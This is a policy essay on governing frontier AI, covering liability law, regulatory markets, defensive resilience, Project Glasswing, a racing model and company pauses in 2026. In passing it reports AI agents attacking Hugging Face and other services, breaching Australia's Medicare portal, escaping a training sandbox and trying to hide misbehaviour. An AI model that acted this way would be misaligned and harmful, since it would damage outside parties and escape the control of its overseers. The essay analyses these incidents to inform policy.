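
Some changes would weaken liability further. In April OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that a developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid paying for such a disaster.

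*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) finds that insurers are pulling back from AI and proposes policies to rebuild the market. Insurers may be retreating because AI is too dangerous, or just because they have too little data to set a price. Either way, a firm without cover loses an outside review of its safety.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants AI companies to be liable but objects when people use liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus (2026) points out in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that somebody still has to write suitable laws or work out how the old ones apply.

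### Where liability fails

Even a perfect court could not make a company pay more than it has. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and that a safeguard would halve the risk.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss (0.1% of that) | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
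| Value of halving the risk | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |

The company faces only a twentieth of the expected harm. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, its expected benefit to society far exceeds its cost, but shareholders would lose money by paying for it. The company would also gain nothing by reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, because either would bankrupt it. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this problem affects most of the expected harm from AI, because that harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

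### Weil's proposal

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would extend liability in three ways.

The first is strict liability, which holds defendants liable however careful they were. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues that it would encourage research into new safety methods, whereas under negligence a firm need only adopt established ones. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, partly because victims cannot see the evidence they would need to prove negligence. Weil has also supported a milder bill in Rhode Island. According to the state legislature, it would make developers liable for harm to people who were not using the AI, unless the user was at fault or the system had met the standard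 of care for a human doing the same task.

He would also make insurance compulsory, with more cover required for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe enough or raised the money to insure itself. This would put the insurer, a more cautious decision-maker, between the developer and the public. But insurers have limited money too. If the company in the illustration bought $1 trillion of cover, it and its insurer together could pay $1.5 trillion, still only 15% of the harm. A rule about deployment could also miss models that a developer uses only internally, such as the agents that OpenAI was still testing when they attacked Hugging Face.

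Weil's most original proposal is that when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and a hundred of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards the victims another $2 billion, or $20 million each.

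That is 200 times the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and thinks state courts or legislatures could reform the doctrine. They could drop the malice requirement more easily than they could overcome a constitutional limit.

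The award also has to be larger if near misses are rarer. In the clinical trial example, $2 billion is the right amount only if the system was certain to reveal its fault in a minor way. If the chance was one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion for the same deterrent effect. In the earlier illustration, with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $10 billion, which the company could pay. With only ten, each would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the company is worth. Weil accepts that his scheme fails if near misses are rare. The incidents of 2026 show that AI systems sometimes fail in minor ways first, but nobody knows how many such failures to expect before a catastrophe.

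Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He would set higher damages for small harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle, but juries would have to estimate how much preventing a small harm reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is another quantity experts cannot yet measure.

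Critics ask how a court could assign a probability like 0.2% to a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem, because they cannot decide how strict to be without estimating the risk, and they have to do so before anything has gone wrong. A jury can at least study an actual failure. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulators would know better, but a regulator who overestimates a risk delays a useful product, whereas a liability system that underestimates it may have no chance to correct the mistake.

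Weil thinks liability works poorly for election interference, foreign developers, governments that build their own AI, and the indirect effects of publishing model weights. He says antitrust exemptions may be needed to ease races between companies, which Sacks opposes. If near misses prove unlikely, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for medicines.

### Regulatory markets

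In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose using competition to improve regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they know how to achieve them. Every AI company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight, while the government would check their results and could revoke their licences.

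This answers part of Hayek's objection, because officials don't have to choose the methods. Private regulators could also pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models, which governments often find difficult. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest and gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers were paying them.

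Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. The threat should work for common harms such as fraud or data leaks, which the government can count. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes. If each release carried a 0.1% chance of disaster, a lax regulator could approve 100 releases and still have about a 90% chance of seeing no disasters. The government would then have to judge the regulator's methods, which would take much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

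*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a different way to discourage leniency. Frontier companies would set up a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents and share safety research. Since one member's disaster would cost all the others money, each would have a reason to be strict with the rest. The insurer's funds would still be far too small to cover a $10 trillion loss, and a reckless company could refuse to join unless the law required it to be insured. Such a law would make companies meet a condition before they acted, as a containment framework would, but an insurer would decide whether they had met it.

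## The case for strengthening defences instead of limiting AI

Licences, treaties and lawsuits all apply to the people who build AI. Another approach is to strengthen the defences of everyone else, especially the hospitals, banks, software maintainers and laboratories that attackers might target or exploit. Its supporters expect attackers to gain dangerous AI capabilities whatever rules the leading companies follow, and they think some limits on AI would leave society less prepared when that happens.

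### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of this view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously while people stayed in charge.

They expect AI to change society over decades, because companies have to turn each new method into products and then reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

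Narayanan and Kapoor also think that most risk arises when people deploy AI, and that the model is a poor place to stop misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the attacker knows the next step. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they also stop fraudsters who don't use AI.

Their objection to nonproliferation is partly practical. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. If the controls worked, thousands of businesses might rely on a few models, and a flaw in one model would expose all the businesses using it, much as computer worms once spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping AI in a few hands would also be poorly prepared if somebody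 leaked the weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. Others, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

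Slow adoption of AI is less reassuring because it also slows defenders. A hospital that needs years to adopt a diagnostic tool may also need years to adopt an AI security system, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it is released.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

They acknowledge part of this problem in a 2026 follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They say their prediction of slow economic change does not apply to misuse, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They still think restrictions can buy a few months at most, but they don't reject every limit. They call export controls on chips "a modest intervention" and think testing models before release could give defenders more time. They mainly oppose measures that act on predicted harms, burden companies for what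 criminals might do, or bypass the normal legislative process.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This is a serious difficulty for their proposal, which depends on the kind of government work they say the United States does badly.

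The attack on Hugging Face led Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) to revise more of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They now think it plausible that AI will tip the balance toward attackers. Their remedies include liability for AI companies and more research on controlling agents. They also want standards for how companies govern themselves, which they describe as a way to "pace the frontier".

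Some evidence still supports Kapoor and Narayanan. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to cause serious harm, which fits the pair's expectation that trouble will appear gradually. That pattern might not survive a sudden jump in ability. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic does not show that a discontinuity has begun, but it makes the exception more important.

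The case for defence does not depend on AI being a normal technology, because slowing down the defenders would be especially harmful if AI is unusually dangerous. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong rejects the comparison with earlier technologies but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

### Speeding up defence selectively

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also wants stronger defences. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that AI is unlike other technologies and calls for unusual care. He proposes "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. People would keep developing technology quickly, but put extra money and talent into the kinds that make it easier to protect people than to attack them.

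Buterin's examples of such technologies include better vaccines and ways to clean indoor air to protect against disease, secure software to protect computers, and tools for checking claims to protect public debate. He prefers defences that people can use without handing power to a central authority. Investors have taken up the idea. During its interview with Buterin, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours promoted a programme that pays founders of defensive start-ups a stipend for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

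What counts as defensive is not always obvious. An air filter is almost useless to an attacker, but a program that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. Misjudging a project does less harm under Buterin's approach than under a ban, because the funder wastes money but does not stop anyone else from building something useful.

Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, would supplement defence with regulation, and prefers to start with liability. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This fallback is a drastic containment measure, and governments would have to build the means of control long before they needed them.

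### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to look for defences. It divides the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops an AI ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on AI act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

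A criminal might use AI to write fraudulent emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. The company can avoid the attack by making employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted beforehand among the real ones can remedy some of the damage. Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy to larger threats.

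| Threat | Avoid the dangerous use | Defend against the initial harm | Remedy the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime; check that account holders are human | Verify genuine media; teach voters about fakes | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Use AI to find and repair flaws; share warnings | Keep backup systems; rehearse restarting the power grid |
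| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human approval; audit decisions | Remove harmful systems from their roles; share incident reports |

Bernardi and colleagues borrow the distinction from climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and building flood defences is adaptation. They present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI, and expect it to become more important as training gets cheaper.

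Adaptation can be slow, however. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. They therefore recommend staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users before everyone else, to give society time to adapt. They count this as a limit on spread because it changes who can use the model.

### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic tried this on a large scale. On 7 April it announced that it would withhold its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and give it to selected defenders. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, had already reported in March that security experts were worried because AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

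According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

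Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. That strengthens the case for restricting access, since exploiting flaws is the part attackers most need. The restriction could matter until around November, when other developers would reach the same level if they kept to the trend. Anthropic itself forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many rivals would have such models within 6 to 12 months of June.

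Some defenders used the time well. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Early on, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that researchers could directly tie only one entry in the public vulnerability catalogue to the project. That count probably understates the work, because developers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a fix.

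A simple inequality shows why patching matters so much. Defenders close a flaw in time if

F + R + I < H + E

where F is the time they take to find it, R the time to write and test a repair, I the time users take to install it, H the head start, and E the time attackers need to find and exploit the flaw once they have a similar model. If AI makes F and E equally short, they cancel out, and the head start has to cover repair and installation. Suppose a repair takes 4 weeks and installation takes 12. Defenders then need more than 16 weeks. If AI cuts the repair time to 1 week, they still need more than 13.

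Firefox can update itself on most users' computers, so fixes are installed quickly. Installation takes much longer at a hospital that cannot easily take its machines out of service. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

The head start was itself a temporary limit on spread, so Glasswing is poor evidence for defence alone and instead supports combining defence with limits. Those limits can also fail. Resilient Cyber cites a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos through a contractor. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient", which seems fair.

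The limit was also not tied to the defenders' progress. On 2 June Anthropic said general release would require safeguards that it had yet to develop. On 9 June, after a nine-week wait, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic has kept some restrictions, and since October security professionals have had to qualify for one of three levels of access to its models' advanced hacking abilities. A stronger version of the scheme would also require checking, before each wider release, how many of the known flaws people had repaired.

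### The PHP repair

In October a different case tested how quickly defenders can act on what they find. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The defenders had found the flaws first, but word leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

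Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. After that, safety depends mainly on how quickly each website's owner installs the update. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. This is encouraging, though five days is a short test. Many small businesses also lack staff who can restrict a website in an emergency, as the BBC's can.

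The wider record up to September was encouraging too. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, without a comparable rise in attacks. Better defences may have helped, or attackers may not have had the best models yet. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-enabled attacks to grow, and argues in the centre's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. For instance, an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital has to be sure that a security agent will not shut down its equipment.

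### Where defence is hardest

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help people detect deception by other AI, and secure computers would obstruct an AI agent that escaped human control as well as a criminal. But if the defending AI systems shared the rogue agent's faults, adding more such systems might not help, and people would need another way to check their work.

Engineered pathogens are probably even harder to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Like Suleyman and Bhaskar, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA. They would also track dangerous materials and have trusted experts look for gaps in the controls. These measures are worthwhile whether or not attackers use AI, but they all have to work before anyone releases a pathogen.

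Responding to a released pathogen means developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and giving it to billions of people. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccines in record time, but the first major authorisations still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. If limits on AI give defenders only a few extra months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, that is too little time to start preparing after a dangerous ability appears, but it could be enough to finish screening systems already under construction. Systems that clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, so builders can install them before anyone knows which disease will spread.

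## Whether competition makes developers take too much risk

Bessent and Sacks think an AI company that is worried about its own models can slow down on its own. If so, the companies are asking the government to solve a problem they could solve themselves. Amodei, Altman and Suleyman think a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful rivals. In that case, shared limits would let companies take precautions that would put any one of them at a disadvantage if it acted alone.

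### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the executives' worry into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, and the first to finish wins. The winner's AI either works or causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

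The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

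The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, don't know how capable either of them is. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and expects to score 0.50. But if one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and expects 0.595 × 0.9 ≈ 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each expects to score 0.25. A team that then went down to 0.4 would expect only 0.595 × 0.4 ≈ 0.24, and one that went back up to 0.6 would also expect about 0.24. Neither can do better by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are worse off than they were with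 total safety.

The general formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the gain is εse/µ. The team wins one race in n, and its AI is then more dangerous by ε, so the loss is ε/n. The two are equal when

s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. Together the formulas give these risks of disaster:

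| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

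When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it leads by Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead can be completely safe.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest case in their model, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know much more about where they stand, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. In the model, such knowledge can increase the risk, so openness could make the race less safe. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and companies that wanted to agree on a limit would need information to check that their rivals were keeping to it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy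 could hinder trust.

### The assumptions that matter most

The model assumes a single race with a single winner. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, and a company that comes second in one round may lead the next. Because a lead may not last, winning a round is worth less, and companies have less reason to gamble. The single-race assumption would become more realistic if recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a permanent one.

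Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions only slow a team down. But carelessness can also slow a team down, because a company may have to stop work after an accident. Amodei argues that a reputation for safety may also help a company hire people and win customers.

Finally, the teams in the model agree about how dangerous each choice is, whereas real companies may each believe that they are the careful one. A commenter on LessWrong's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic putting the odds of a good outcome at about 80% if it gets there first and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, even for a company that cares only about safety. But two companies could both reason this way, and at least one of them would be wrong about being the safer developer.

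Developers could take too much risk even without competition. A lone team in the model would choose total safety, because safety only slows it down and it has nobody to beat. But a real monopoly would save money by skimping on safety, and it would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe too large for it to pay for.

### The race to the top

Amodei grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but he believes a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He says that some recruits reward good practice by choosing Anthropic and telling other companies why, and that customers and the media sometimes reward it too. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. He admits that staying at the front of the field gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds everyone up.

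The race to the top fits into the race model fairly easily. Suppose recruits and customers help a careful team regain a fifth of the speed it loses by taking precautions. The winner is then the team with the highest c − 0.8s, which has the same effect as raising µ from 1 to 1.25. In the two-team example, the risk falls from 50% to 37.5%. If the team regains half the lost speed, µ rises to 2 and the risk falls to zero, or to 42% if the teams know each other's capabilities. Both kinds of race can therefore happen at once, and how far the risk falls depends on how large the rewards for safety are.

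The best evidence for Amodei's view is that other companies adopted similar policies after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that the policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

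But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund point out that the old promise always had an escape clause and gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They think it is better to be honest about a promise the company would not keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

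Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now makes delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If its rivals can all make such an argument for their own models, it will wait as long as it takes to match their safety. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic makes no firm promise to wait, but would "strongly consider" a pause. This is much like the leader's behaviour in the race model, where safety depends on the size of the lead.

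Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces, if it can do so at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do it. So far, the race to the top has spread policies and safeguards that companies could manage, but it did not preserve the most demanding promise.

### OpenAI's pauses

Caution can set a developer back against its competitors, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic differed on whether to pause. In July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow work on its next model, Astra, because of its possible hacking ability. A week later Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 18 August OpenAI announced a pause anyway, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*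 (2026).

In the simplest version of the race model, no company stops while its closest rival carries on. But OpenAI did pause part of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and product work continued. Anthropic's position was also closer to OpenAI's than it had seemed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

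OpenAI had reasons to pause besides conscience. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Its heads of ethics and of safety systems had already left. This supports Amodei's claim that staff can make a company more careful. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. In early September, while Altman was discussing a joint pause with rivals, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of capacity loses less by training fewer models, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers.

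The second pause went further. After an agent escaped from a training sandbox, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", in a passage that Constantin quotes without giving a figure. They may well be right, but they were arguing for shared rules at the time, and a high cost helps that argument. Earlier in the month, Altman had said that the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)).

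During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the decision followed concerns from OpenAI's own researchers. Holding back a model is stronger evidence than a statement about costs, because competitors can go on selling theirs. However, the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had much to gain from looking responsible.

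### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

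This delay is better evidence against the race model than either of OpenAI's pauses, because Amodei says no accident prompted it. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks before the announcement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so it now had public shareholders to answer to. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of the lead.

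Outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic would have done without the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay. OpenAI also slowed down that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks relative to OpenAI.

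A sincere delay can also be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right, companies could compete hard on safety, delay their models by weeks at a time, and still take far too much risk.

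### Harm to outsiders

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

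These incidents do not prove that competition made OpenAI careless, since a monopoly could have made the same mistakes. Since July the company has introduced monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and triggers a pause if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. It could presumably have built something similar sooner, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was in too much of a hurry or had not foreseen the need.

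For three months, customers and recruits could not punish OpenAI for the Medicare breach because even the Australian government did not know about it. OpenAI's first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, although most of the 19 cases were older. This suggests that publicity helped prompt the pause, unless OpenAI learned of the earlier cases late. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases, since a company that cared only about its reputation might have kept quiet.

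### The dismissed researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

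The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. AI companies have secrets worth protecting, including some that would help a thief or a less careful developer. But the race to the top relies on employees like these. They are often the first to know that a safeguard is weak, and recruits, customers and evaluators learn of it partly through them. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, those communications could be harmful even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

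### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of what companies do when a rival is close behind. In the race model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. Researchers could test this by comparing how long a company delays training or releasing a model for safety with the size of its lead at the time. They would need to know the original schedule, which embedded evaluators could record in advance. Otherwise a company can describe any delay as a safety measure.

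They could also measure the rewards for safety directly. If Amodei is right, a company that pauses should find it easier to hire and keep researchers, and lose few customers or even gain some. Companies already have figures on job offers, resignations and cancelled contracts, though they have little reason to publish the unflattering ones.

Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If another company overtakes it before then and Anthropic still waits to finish the security work, that will be good evidence that a developer can put safety first under pressure. If Anthropic begins training with the work incomplete because a rival has caught up, the case for limits that bind every company will be much stronger.

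## What happened when other powerful technologies were restricted

If a company cannot slow down alone, it needs limits that also bind its rivals. Governments and scientists have restricted several powerful technologies since the Second World War, and some of those restrictions have held for decades, although Suleyman's law of spread suggests that such limits eventually fail.

A restriction can prevent something or only delay it. Nobody can confirm that something will never happen, so history can show at most that a restriction has worked so far. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people undervalue delay. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she describes a habit of assuming that stalling AI achieves nothing if nobody can stall it forever. A successful delay would give Amodei what he is asking for, whereas MIRI's treaty might have to hold for decades.

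### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting India, which had tested a device the year before. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts nine today.

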